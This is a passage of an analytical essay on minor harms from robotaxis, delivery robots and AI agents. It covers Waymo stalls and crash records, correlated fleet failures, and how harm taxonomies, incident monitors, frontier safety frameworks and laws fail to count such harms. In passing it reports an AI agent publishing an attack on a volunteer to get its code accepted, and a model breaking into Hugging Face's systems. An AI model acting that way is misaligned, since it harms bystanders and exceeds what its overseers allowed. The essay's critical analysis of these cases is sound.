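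California went further on 11 November, when its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. There were no injuries or collisions, so the state was acting on near misses. It had good reason to take them seriously, because Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May to fix how its cars handled construction zones (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The new incidents suggest that the fixes had not solved the underlying problem.

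### Fewer crashes and blocked streets

Waymo's crash record suggests the opposite. The company found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

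Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so its record from earlier years may not apply to today's cars. The average may also be a poor guide to safety on freeways, because Waymo only began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025 and most of the 270 million miles were probably on other roads. Still, a gap this large is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people in crashes.

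Driverless cars can crash rarely and still get in the way often, because stopping when unsure prevents some collisions but causes obstructions. A company could probably reduce stalls by making its cars stop less readily, but they might then hit more people. A high number of stalls is therefore poor evidence that a fleet is about to have a serious crash. A low crash rate also doesn't show that the fleet is safe around ambulances, because crash statistics don't include patients who die when a stalled car delays the paramedics.

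### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that minor accidents point to major ones owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that among 330 similar accidents to the same person, 300 would cause no injury, 29 would cause a minor injury and one would cause a major injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. When a worker slips on an oily floor, it is largely luck whether they get up unhurt or break a hip. An employer who cleans up the oil after a first, harmless slip may prevent a broken hip.

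Near-miss reporting relies on the same reasoning. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976 so that others can learn from one crew's narrow escape.

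Heinrich's exact numbers deserve little trust. The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can find the records behind them. He also argued that preventing frequent, minor accidents doesn't reduce severe ones in proportion, because severe accidents often have different causes. Heinrich's estimate was about similar accidents, but managers came to apply the triangle to everything that went wrong in a workplace, even though preventing cut fingers in the canteen doesn't make a boiler less likely to explode.

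Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company could have learned much more about the danger from problems during earlier start-ups than from its record on everyday injuries such as falls. That record was good, and an independent panel later criticised BP for relying on injury rates to judge the risk of a major accident. The explosion happened after workers overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. The US Chemical Safety Board found that most earlier start-ups had also involved high liquid levels in that tower.

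### When a small failure is a warning

A small failure is a good warning of a severe one if the same mechanism could cause both and only the circumstances would have to change. The more other things would have to go wrong, the weaker the warning.

| Small failure | Severe event | What else would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A car freezes on a quiet street | A car blocks an ambulance with a dying patient | The ambulance needs to use that street |
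| A car illegally passes a stopped school bus | A car hits a child | A child is in the way, and the car fails to stop for them |
| A car enters a closed construction zone | A car hits a worker | A worker is in the way, and the car fails to stop for them |
| Cars beep all night at a charging lot | A car hits a pedestrian | A separate failure, unrelated to the beeping |

The inference from small failures to large ones is strongest for stalled cars, because a stalled car can block an ambulance without a second fault. If a fleet stalls twice as often, at similar times and places, it should block about twice as many ambulances. Most of those ambulances will find another way, as the one in Austin did, but a city can still estimate the risk by counting stalls on quiet streets.

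School buses are a slightly weaker case. By spring 2026 Austin's school district had issued at least 25 tickets to Waymo for passing stopped buses. One car drove past "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road. To hit a child, a car would also have to fail to detect the child or fail to brake in time. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, which suggests that this is rare. But the law makes drivers wait because a child may appear too late for anyone to stop, so it is risky to depend on the brakes alone. The district also said that the violations continued after Waymo updated its software, which makes them more worrying than 25 isolated mistakes.

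Incident counts need careful interpretation even when the incidents share the same mechanism. Austin's public record of problems with driverless cars grew from 230 to 248 entries in about two months, but the city does not verify the reports. Publicity may explain some of the increase, as with the Chicago petition. A drop in reports could mean that police officers had grown tired of filing them.

The same test applies to the catastrophes that many AI safety researchers worry about. A delivery robot that blocks a kerb ramp because it can't predict where people are going has little in common with an AI system that deliberately deceives its developers. An agent that attacks a volunteer to get its code accepted, as apparently happened at matplotlib, is a more relevant warning, because a more capable agent might also harm people who stand in the way of its goal. But this is only one case, and a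 person may have ordered the attack.

### When a whole fleet stops at once

Counting small failures works less well if the failures are correlated, meaning that many machines tend to fail at the same time, usually from a common cause. Robots and driverless cars are prone to correlated failures because a fleet shares software, maps and remote staff. In Chicago, for example, one deployment error sent a cluster of Coco's robots onto the same pavement.

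Suppose that each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given evening. If the stalls are independent, one car stalls per evening on average, and the chance that ten or more stall on the same evening is about one in nine million. In a second fleet of the same size, cars never stall individually, but on one evening in 1,000 a common fault stops all of them. The average is still one stall per evening, but the whole fleet stops about once every three years. Before its first stoppage, the second fleet would have a perfect record, so nobody could have detected the danger by counting small failures.

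A correlated failure occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

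A backlog like this can grow quickly. If remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and cars send 90, nobody waits long. If the cars send 150, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After half an hour, 1,500 requests are waiting, and the next car to ask would wait 15 minutes in the road for an answer. (These numbers are also invented.) Each request might still be sensible, so testing a single car would not reveal the problem.

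More than 1,500 Waymos stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The Voice of San Francisco describes almost 1,600 "stoppages", so the total may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

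These figures form a triangle rather like Heinrich's, with about one serious obstruction for every 530 stoppages. That ratio can't be applied to an ordinary evening, when there are fewer emergencies and an ambulance can more easily go round a stalled car. There may also have been more than three cases, because the city's records are incomplete. Its transport agency, SFMTA, wrote in a filing to the state regulator that it could not give a comprehensive view of how the cars had affected the emergency response.

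Waymo says it is giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should make the same failure less likely, but other unusual conditions can still affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, KQED (2026) reports. Several of the company's cars also ran out of battery in heavy holiday traffic and had to be towed, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

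### Do small failures build up?

The power cut supports the claim that small failures build up to large ones, in this case over hours. One officer in Austin cleared one car in about two minutes, whereas a dispatcher in San Francisco spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for emergency crews, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Dispatchers called the line 31 times, the city's emergency director said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Each stalled car was harder to remove because so many others had stalled too. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suspects that such a jam is hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent, because staff may have to move particular cars first.

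But the build-up ended once the power returned and Waymo had collected its cars. Small failures can accumulate only if each leaves something behind that makes the next one worse. During the power cut, each failure left a longer queue and a more crowded street. A car that stalls in March and drives away leaves neither for a car that stalls in July, so years of separate stalls do not obviously add up to a disaster.

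Dependence on driverless cars could build up over years. Smith wants emergency plans to account for the possibility that many people in a city will rely on the cars, and he cites a federal advisory committee that recommended studying how a loss of skills or workers could affect evacuations. If residents had given up their own cars, or never learned to drive, a fleet that stopped during a wildfire could leave them stranded. This is a plausible route to severe harm, but small failures would not cause it. People would come to depend on the cars because they usually worked, and frequent stalls might encourage them to keep an alternative.

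Small failures can also make a city better prepared. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. In Austin, the transport campaigner Jay Blazek Crossley noted that four years earlier police had no system for getting into a driverless car and moving it. But crews spend time on a private company's cars as they learn, and Smith argues that they are effectively subsidising the industry. Whether repeated failures leave a city weaker depends on whether the people involved learn from one failure before the next.

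### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Some researchers argue that small failures could build up to a large one across society as a whole. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. A decisive risk involves a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. An accumulative risk develops through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

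The argument for accumulative risk begins with the premise that AI causes or worsens many serious but survivable problems, including manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust. There is good evidence for some of these. The next premise is that the problems reinforce each other. For example, fake videos may do more damage in a country where people already distrust the news. This is plausible, but problems can also offset each other, since people who have seen many fakes may become harder to fool.

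The third premise is that these interacting problems reduce society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb a shock and recover. This is the weakest step, particularly for nuisance. Kasirzadeh discusses much more serious problems than blocked pavements, so anyone who adds small irritations to the list has to explain how they reduce resilience. For example, if AI agents sent so many emails that people stopped reading mail from strangers, someone might miss a real warning. But most people would also hear about an emergency from their phone, the news or a neighbour, and nobody seems to have shown that unwanted email has made a society less able to cope with emergencies.

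Finally, the argument depends on a shock turning this weakness into a permanent collapse. This is also a strong assumption, because societies have recovered from wars, famines and pandemics. Past recoveries don't guarantee future ones, but a society could become noticeably less resilient and still be far from collapse.

Researchers could test on a smaller scale whether small failures make a city less resilient. If they do, ambulances should gradually get slower in districts with many stalled cars, even on days when no car stalls. Power cuts of a similar size should also cause more disruption over time. If ambulance times stayed the same and the city recovered faster from each power cut, that would suggest people were adapting.

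### The Trajectory Neglect Thesis

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) builds on Kasirzadeh's work but makes a more modest claim. Its Trajectory Neglect Thesis is that people underestimate harms that depend on a long history of AI use, because safety work prioritizes vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. The paper mostly discusses chatbots. For example, someone might repeatedly ask a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer could be acceptable, but over several weeks the chatbot might make it harder for the person to consider any other explanation.

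The argument starts from the fact that gradual harms are hard to see. They have no single dramatic moment, it is hard to tell whether AI caused them, and researchers have to decide what to measure and for how long. Li and colleagues are right that a harm can be hard to see without being minor, but it can also be hard to see because it is tiny or doesn't exist. Poor visibility is a reason to look more carefully, but it isn't evidence for or against a serious harm.

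Research on social media supports the general point that acceptable parts can add up to a harmful whole, though it doesn't show how often they do. One study found that people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Another found that social media use was associated with better moods for some adolescents and worse moods for others. Someone checking posts one at a time would miss both patterns.

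Li and colleagues then apply the lesson to chatbots. They hypothesize that chatbots might have a stronger effect because they can respond to a person's latest objection, remember earlier conversations and advise on many parts of life. The evidence they cite is mixed. In a three-week study, repeated conversations with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. A four-week trial found no significant effects from the type of chatbot or conversation the researchers assigned. Participants who used the chatbot more tended to do worse, but they chose how much to use it, so they may have turned to it because they were already struggling.

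The last step is to recommend testing long sequences of conversations, following users over time and reporting what the evidence covers. These measures are sensible for a product that people use every day for personal advice, even if the harms turn out to be moderate. They would cost money and could delay useful products. They could also invade privacy because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, detecting a harmful pattern may require access to sensitive conversations.

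None of these steps shows that gradual harms make society less resilient. The paper mentions that accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe, but it doesn't explain how, and it doesn't claim that such harms are as severe as existential ones. Anyone who cites the thesis as evidence that everyday nuisance could end in disaster therefore still relies on Kasirzadeh's claim that many problems together reduce resilience, which is the least supported part of the argument.

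The thesis is more useful for finding harms that incident counts miss, such as a wheelchair user giving up on a street where robots keep blocking the kerb ramps. Researchers could follow the same residents for a year to see which places they stop visiting.

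## What taxonomies, incident records and safety frameworks count

Governments and companies can't observe every harm AI does, so most of what they know about these harms depends on categories and definitions written in advance. A harm taxonomy is an ordered list of the kinds of harm a technology can do. Incident records collect events that have happened, and frontier safety frameworks are developers' published policies for limiting severe risks from their most capable models. A small harm may go uncounted if it has no category or falls below a threshold.

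Five small events, modelled on the cases in California, Chicago and elsewhere, can be used to test what the taxonomies, incident records and safety frameworks count. Robotaxis beep outside a block of flats and wake a household on one night. A delivery robot waits on a kerb ramp for a minute, leaving a wheelchair user stuck in the road but unhurt. An AI agent sends a stranger one polite, truthful email. Another agent publishes an attack on a named volunteer. A company keeps a robot's video of a passer-by for a month.

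The table applies eight documents and databases to these five events. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues started in 2024, collects risks from existing taxonomies, and Perlo and colleagues wrote a taxonomy for embodied AI. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are frontier safety frameworks. SB 53 is California's law on the most capable AI models, and the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident". BS 8611 is a British guide to ethical hazards in robot design. Most of these documents don't discuss events like these, so many of the table's entries are judgements.

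| | Night of beeping | Blocked kerb ramp | Unwanted email | Hostile post | Stored recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | No clear place | As a technical failure | No clear place | As toxic content | As a privacy risk |
| Perlo and colleagues | No | Only if someone is hurt | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | As a privacy risk |
| OECD monitor | Yes, but labels vary | Labels vary | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
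| OpenAI framework | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic framework | No | No | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No | No | No | Unlikely | Possibly |
| BS 8611 | As stress or discomfort | As stress or discomfort | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | As a privacy risk |

The stored recording is the easiest to classify, because privacy has been a standard category for years. The email is the hardest, even though the emails agents send can outnumber the ramps a fleet of robots blocks.

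### Where the taxonomies put small harms

The MIT repository has seven broad domains, including privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and failures of the AI system itself, but none for nuisance or obstruction. Because the repository draws on existing taxonomies, it probably omits harms that earlier researchers overlooked.

A robot that misjudges a kerb ramp fits under the repository's subdomain for systems that perform unreliably. The beeping cars don't fit there, because they were working as designed when they sounded a warning while reversing. A scheme built around what can go wrong with an AI system can easily leave out harms from systems that work as intended. The repository also sorts risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the harm came before or after deployment. These categories don't show how severe a harm is or how often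 it happens.

Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social risks. The physical risks are deliberate and accidental harm, and the social risks include bias, unclear liability and unhealthy relationships with robots. They have no category for nuisance or obstruction, even though the machines they discuss share space with the public. In their example of a "physical logjam", a swarm of robots gets stuck, and the harm comes when the robots run people over while trying to free themselves. The cluster of Coco robots in Chicago was also a logjam, but the robots ran nobody over, so there would be little to record under this taxonomy.

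The paper's purpose helps explain their omission. It was meant to persuade policymakers that the rules for industrial robots and driverless cars leave serious gaps, and a blocked ramp would have been a weaker example than a hijacked robot. But a city that used the taxonomy as a checklist for permits might never ask a company how much of the pavement its robots take up.

In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) based their taxonomy on recorded events and their effects on people. They argue that existing taxonomies mostly serve practitioners and governments and often overlook the wider public. More than 25 volunteers worked on the new taxonomy from June 2023, drawing on over 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database. They tested drafts by having several people classify the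 same incident, then revised the definitions where the answers differed.

The resulting taxonomy has nine main categories and 69 subcategories. The main categories include psychological and reputational harm but not nuisance or obstruction, so lost sleep and a hostile post can both be classified. The blocked ramp is harder to classify because the wheelchair user in the example has no injury and may not be especially upset, but has lost a minute and the use of a public street.

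The 2023 AI Harm Framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harms from intangible ones, and harms that have happened from those that might, according to Abercrombie and colleagues. The blocked ramp involves both actual and possible harm, since it has already caused a delay and could lead to a car hitting the person in the road. CSET also included guidance on adapting the framework, so a city could add its own category for obstruction and keep the rest.

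*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Alan Chan and colleagues, lists four features that make a system more agentic: it pursues goals, plans over long periods, affects the world directly, and works without detailed instructions. Chan and colleagues expected some of the harm to fall on people whom the designers had not considered. The paper has no category for pestering, but its description fits the thank-you emails that AI Village agents later sent to strangers well, because the agents had a vague goal, acted without approval, and reached people outside the project.

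People classify incidents less consistently when they have to choose between dozens of overlapping labels. Abercrombie and colleagues also quote the UN's AI advisory board, which called a complete list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". Still, adding an entry for blocking people's way would hardly make a list of 69 unmanageable. Without that entry, one person might file a blocked ramp under discrimination, another might file it under accidents and a third might not file it at all, so nobody could count how many such incidents there were.

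### Incidents in the news

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, and nuisance can count as harm to communities. The OECD's incident monitor logged the honking cars in San Francisco on the stated grounds that lost sleep was an actual harm to the community and to personal wellbeing.

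The OECD monitor also includes the Santa Monica charging lots, in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Cause Community Disruption and Service Failure in California*, and the two Chicago bus shelters. For the shelters, though, it lists economic or property harm, with the government as the affected party. The explanation in that entry includes safety hazards from the robots' encounters with pedestrians, but pedestrians are not listed among those affected. The monitor might not have logged the incidents if the robots had blocked the pavement beside the shelters without breaking any glass.

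An AI system wrote these explanations, and the OECD warns that they do not represent its official views. They are also inconsistent. The record for the charging lots includes ten news articles mainly about the Santa Monica dispute. The monitor labelled five of them as incidents and five as "complementary information", meaning background that describes neither a harm nor a plausible future one. According to the explanation for a Gizmodo article, noise and light "do not meet the threshold" for an incident, but according to the one for a Fox 11 article, the same disturbances had directly harmed residents' health and quality of life.

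Only one of the five articles from December 2025 counted as an incident, compared with four of the five from January 2026. The December coverage was largely about Waymo's lawsuit. By the time the January articles appeared, the city had asked a judge to restrict the lots and had put forward statements from residents. Whether a nuisance counts may depend on whether the reporter described someone losing sleep, though ten articles are too few to be sure.

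Even that can't explain every difference. Two outlets ran a story with the same headline about Waymo cars idling illegally in Houston. The monitor labelled one version an incident, because of privacy concerns, and the other complementary information. It also labelled a story about Waymo's "rough week" in California an incident in one newspaper and only a hazard in another. If the articles were reprints, as the headlines suggest, the labels are partly noise. Abercrombie and colleagues looked for disagreements like these to help them fix their definitions, and the OECD could do the same.

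The number of records is also a poor measure of the number of events, because one record can cover several. The Santa Monica record combines more than a year of disturbance at two lots with the power cut that stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco, because news stories mentioned them together. One entry could therefore include 85 beeps in one night, a year of such nights and a citywide breakdown.

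More fundamentally, the monitor can only find events that somebody has written about. The AIAAIC Repository has the same weakness, since its roughly 1,500 entries rest on an estimated 10,000 media, research, legal and other reports, or nearly seven per entry. A robot filmed going through a glass shelter will easily get that much coverage, but a person who waits a minute for a ramp will get none. Abercrombie and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to disclose incidents and that the public often fails to report them.

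Like the Chicago petition, news-based records can show that a kind of harm exists and how it came about, but not how often it happens. Entries may increase simply because journalists have become more interested in robots.

Developers can see some things that journalists can't. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track, investigate and disclose unintended behavior by its models. It came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. An agent's attack on a volunteer, made on its own initiative, might belong in a record like this if the developer found out about it. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh made it harder for any developer to find out by switching between models from several companies. The record would be no use for tracking robots that block kerb ramps,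 because most delivery robots are other companies' products.

### The thresholds in safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks cover only harms above a severity threshold. Some AI laws work in a similar way, partly because lawmakers borrowed from the companies' frameworks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

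| Document | Term | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Catastrophic risk | The most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
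| EU AI Act | Serious incident | One death or serious harm to one person's health, among other things |

OpenAI's threshold is "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage on the scale of a national disaster. The company says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

OpenAI tracks a risk under the framework only if it meets five conditions, one of which is severity. There must also be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be felt immediately or be impossible to put right.

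A flood of personalised emails could arguably meet every condition except severity. Agents make it far cheaper to write to a million strangers, the recipients notice at once, and researchers could measure how many emails a model sends when given a vague goal. The other conditions exclude gradual harms, even severe ones. Traffic noise contributes to tens of thousands of early deaths a year in Europe, well above OpenAI's threshold for severity, but the harm builds up over years, governments can reduce it, and ordinary cars already cause it. If driverless cars made a similar noise, it would still fail the last two conditions.

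OpenAI dropped persuasion from the second version of the framework because it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". Even the first version would not have caught the attack on Shambaugh, because the highest level in that version was for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief, and about three quarters of the people who commented on the dispute were not persuaded.

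OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, seemed close to the framework's top level for cyberattacks. Neither event involved everyday nuisance. OpenAI still used the existing framework on 1 September, when it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, and it does not appear to have released a replacement since.

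Anthropic's policy puts no number on "catastrophic risk", a term it uses for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of the policy as current on 2 December. The policy sets out four situations that call for stronger protection. Two involve chemical or biological weapons, one involves AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one involves AI that can automate research. The last mentions robotics as a field in which very fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries, but it does not mention robots on the pavement.

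Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which was current in December 2025, uses capability levels at which a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm", according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. An agent that attacks someone to get its code accepted could be misaligned in this sense, but the harm would be far too small to count as severe.

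METR compared the policies of twelve companies, and some cover more than catastrophic harm. Cohere's covers illegal discrimination and insecure code, and Nvidia's includes large-scale unlawful discrimination. A company can therefore choose to include harms that can affect one person at a time in a frontier framework. However, none of the twelve policies lists nuisance, obstruction or harassment among its main threats, even though two of the companies, Google and Nvidia, make AI models for robots.

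### The thresholds in law

SB 53 has a much lower threshold than OpenAI's framework, but it is stricter in requiring that the harm come from a "single incident". That incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Harms on different days or in different places can't be added together, so a fleet that delayed everyone in California every morning would never reach the threshold.

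The incident must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft. The listed incidents don't include harassment. The law covers only models trained with an enormous amount of computing power, which probably excludes the software in a delivery robot.

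Developers must report to the state some events that are far less serious than a catastrophe. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured as a result, that is a "critical safety incident". A hostile post would not qualify, because it causes no bodily injury. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document published in May, explains how the company complies with this law and with the EU's code of practice. It also refers to "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", so it does not cover everyday events either.

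The EU AI Act comes closest to the scale of a single person. Under the Act, a serious incident can be one death, serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Being blocked at a kerb ramp for a minute would not qualify unless it led to such harm, for example if a vehicle hit the person waiting. One night of lost sleep would not count as serious harm to health, but chronic sleep loss might if a doctor could connect it to the cars.

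The Act also counts breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights as serious incidents, whether or not anyone is injured. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so a company's unlawful storage of video of passers-by might count as a serious incident even if nobody ever watched the video. But a robot company might not have to report it, because the duty to report falls mainly on providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk and on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

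The SAFE AI Act, still only a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026. Relying on liability would avoid the threshold problem. If the agent that attacked Shambaugh acted alone, Transformer's description of the bill fits the attack better than anything in the safety frameworks. He would not have had to find the anonymous operator, but he would still have had to identify which company's model wrote the post. Much would depend on what a court accepted as damage, and few people would sue over an email that took twenty seconds to read.

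### What developers cover elsewhere

A company with a "no" in the table may still address the harm elsewhere. Anthropic writes in its framework that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and refers readers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, is meant to stop people using the company's products to cause "real-world harm", which need not be severe. It includes guidelines for AI agents, and Anthropic can warn customers who break the rules, slow their access or cut them off. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the new version adds controls for physical actions that its model Claude takes on its own. It also draws on cases of misuse for surveillance, and it puts the rules on deceptive campaigns, whether political or commercial, into one section that covers fake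 accounts and attempts to hide who is behind a message.

These rules would cover an operator who ran a thousand agents under false names, but probably not one honest email to a stranger. The AI Village agents named the project in their emails, so they were not hiding who they were. The policy also binds only people who use Anthropic's products, so it could not help Waymo's neighbours in Santa Monica if the cars run on Waymo's own software.

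OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". This plainly covers an operator who orders an attack on a volunteer. It is less clear how it applies to an operator who gives an agent strong opinions and then stops paying attention, because a usage policy mostly governs what people choose to do with a product.

Companies address the agent's own choices in documents about model behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model to weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, instructs its models to limit a task's side effects and to tell the user about them. An agent that followed either document closely would be less likely to send two hundred unsolicited emails. But these instructions don't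 produce a public count of how often agents fail to follow them.

Anthropic came closer to a method for weighing small harms in *Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms* (2025). The paper considers physical, psychological, economic and societal impacts, as well as impacts on people's autonomy. For each, it looks at factors such as how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect, who they are and how long it would last. These are nearly the same quantities as in the formula for cumulative burden, so a slight harm to a very large number of people could in principle get attention. But the paper gives no weights, so outsiders can't tell how many lost minutes Anthropic would treat as equal to one serious injury, or whether it would compare them at all.

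A usage policy also gives bystanders fewer ways to check what a company does than a safety framework gives the public. Under its framework, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and seeks outside reviews of them. Someone whose inbox is full of emails from AI agents can complain to the company, but may never learn whether it acted.

### Robot standards

Engineering safety standards are older than most AI safety frameworks. ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, such as those that fetch things or carry people around. Its aim is to prevent injury, so it covers noise as a health hazard, and a robot that stops gently in front of someone has behaved safely. The standard was not written for delivery robots, but Serve's decision to treat a full stop as the fail-safe state reflects the same thinking. That decision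 helped cause the collision with Mark Chaney's mobility scooter.

BS 8611, which the British standards body first published in 2016, is much broader. Designers who follow it look for "ethical harm", which includes damage to psychological wellbeing, such as stress, embarrassment and discomfort. That definition would easily cover a robot that repeatedly strands a wheelchair user in the road and one that records people without their knowledge. The guide is the only document in the table that covers all three of the robot events. But it is only guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking any rule, and it has no threshold for how bad discomfort must be to justify a redesign.

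Only ISO 4448, the draft standard for robots in public places, deals with obstruction directly. A city that wrote its rules into permits could define blocking a ramp as, for instance, staying on it for more than ten seconds (an invented threshold) while someone is waiting. The robots could log every breach, because they already record where they are, how long they have stopped and whether a person is nearby. The city could then count breaches without relying on journalists, petitions or repeated phone calls from wheelchair users.

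## Whether safety frameworks built for catastrophe should cover these harms

The safety frameworks of the leading AI developers don't apply to a blocked kerb ramp or a flood of unwanted email. The argument for changing this has five premises:

1. Nuisance, obstruction, pestering, harassment and covert surveillance by robots and AI agents are real harms.
2. AI safety aims to prevent harm from AI systems.
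3. No principled line based on severity shuts small harms out.
4. Other institutions do not handle these harms well enough.
5. Covering them would gain more than it costs.

If all five claims are true, developers should cover these harms in their frameworks. The argument depends mostly on the last two. The first three establish only that small harms are within the field's scope, and plenty of real harms within a field's scope don't deserve anyone's time this year.

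### Real harms or ordinary annoyances

A critic of the first premise would say that most of these events are too trivial to count as harms. Courts expect people to put up with some annoyance from their neighbours, and someone who takes five seconds to walk round a robot has lost almost nothing. Counting that delay as a harm would mean counting the delay from every slow website too.

British telephone regulation offers a useful precedent because it treats annoyance as a harm when somebody keeps causing it. Call centres use software that dials many numbers at once, and if more people answer than there are staff free to talk, some hear only silence. *Persistent Misuse* (2016) explains how Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, deals with this. Anyone who uses a phone network in a way that causes "unnecessary annoyance, inconvenience or anxiety" is misusing it, and Ofcom can impose a penalty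 of up to £2 million if the misuse is persistent. It usually examines six to 12 weeks of calls to see whether there were too many to blame on human error or a one-off fault. Ofcom's *Refresher messaging on Silent and Abandoned Calls* (January 2026) reminded companies that the rules still apply.

Silent calls resemble the harms that robots and agents cause. A machine produces them, usually nobody intends them, and many of the people who answer have never dealt with the company. The first premise is therefore sound for patterns, such as a ramp that robots block every week. It is also sound for single events that are serious for the person involved, such as Mark Chaney's collision in West Hollywood, but it is doubtful for one polite email.

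### What AI safety is for

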